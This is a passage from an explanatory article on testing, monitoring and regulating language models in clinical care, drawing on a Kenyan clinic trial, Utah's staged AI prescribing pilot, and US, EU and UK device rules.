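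Clinicians should start to use the model only after that, a few at a time. Penda gave its second version to half of its clinicians, which limited the harm from any fault and provided a comparison group. The hospital should decide beforehand what rate of harmful advice would stop the rollout.

Monitoring has to continue after that, and it should track both the quality of the advice and what clinicians do with it. Simple counts can mislead. At Penda, the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red signal fell from 45 to 35 percent. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfy the tool. Only a review of the patients, or at least of what happened to them next, could distinguish between these explanations.

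Each model update requires new tests, because the earlier results came from the earlier version. Trials are too slow to keep up with updates. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025, and its report was accepted in June 2026, when GPT-4o was long out of date. A practical compromise is for the hospital to keep a private set of local cases, retest the model on them after each update, and repeat the silent trial if the answers change noticeably. The hospital's contract should also require the supplier to announce updates in advance.

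### Utah's staged pilot

Utah shows how oversight can loosen in stages. The state first allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On October 5, 2026, with the state's approval, an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, began issuing new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

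| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The task is well chosen because acne is common and rarely dangerous, and a wrong cream usually causes irritation that a later review can still correct. Reviewing on the same timetable would be reckless for blood thinners, where an error might be found too late.

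If physicians find no serious error in the pilot's first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 percent. If they find none in 500, it could still be about 0.6 percent, which may be low enough for acne treatment. The pilot would provide better evidence if it also compared patients' skin some weeks later with that of people who saw a doctor, since approval shows only that a physician found the prescription reasonable.

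### What the rules require

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker offers it for. A program sold to help diagnose or treat patients can qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't, even if doctors consult it every day, unless its maker offers it for that purpose.

In the United States, companies generally have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their clinical tools are safe and effective for their intended use. Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt. To qualify, it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must advise health professionals and not patients, and it must let them review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can see the reasons will not depend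 mainly on the software. The results from Chanda and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, because seeing sources sometimes led physicians to give up a correct answer. For tools that are not exempt, a company can ask the FDA to approve planned updates in advance, together with the tests each one must pass.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter. It places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The maker must provide a clinical evaluation for the intended patients and keep collecting evidence after the software goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

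Great Britain still applies its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which let manufacturers of much low-risk software declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. In England, National Health Service standards also require both the supplier and the hospital to assess the clinical risks of a new system before staff use it.

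A medical examination score is not sufficient evidence under any of these systems. A company could include a MedQA score in its file as a laboratory test of knowledge, but it would still have to show that the product does its stated job. In the United States, however, companies don't have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling exempt tools. A benchmark score may be the main evidence a buyer sees for such a tool, which makes the hospital's own tests more important.

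### Too early, or too late?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT researcher who commented on the comparison of clinical tools, told Spichak that nobody has shown that any of these systems improves patient outcomes, and she thinks the evidence does not justify claims of benefit. Bean and colleagues concluded that current models are not ready for direct patient care, according to Nature Asia (2026). On this view, a hospital that adopts a model because of its examination scores is experimenting on patients without the safeguards of a trial.

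Others reply that delaying the use of these models also harms patients. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), in the American magazine Reason, points to research on emergency patients in which OpenAI's o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis at triage in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for two experienced physicians. Brown argues that AI might improve outcomes "if we let them" and criticises state laws as obstacles. But the laws cited, in Nevada and Illinois, concern AI therapy and mental health care, so hospitals could still use a model for diagnosis.

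Some advocates suspect that human checking makes results worse. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on an argument that physicians distrust advice from algorithms even when they know it is more accurate, and that relying on AI may erode physicians' skills. The article cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The trial by Goh and colleagues is consistent with this argument, as are the Kenyan clinicians who ignored valid alerts. But better performance on written cases does not show that a model could work alone.

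The case against delay is strongest where patients would otherwise get poor care or none. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the model cost four US cents per patient, less than the clinics' patients saved on antibiotics. Their best estimate of its effect was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right and applies to all of Penda's visits, which exceed 1,000 a day, then treatment fails for about five more patients each day the clinics go without the tool. If the true effect is zero, patients lose almost nothing by waiting.

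Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies what the model would be used for. The Kenyan evidence justifies continued, monitored use of a tool that warns clinicians and leaves decisions to them, in clinics where errors are common. It doesn't justify giving patients the same model in place of those clinicians.

According to Spichak, more than 80 percent of American physicians already use AI tools in their practice. If a hospital postpones a decision on language models, its doctors will go on using them without local tests, agreed limits or any record of what went wrong.
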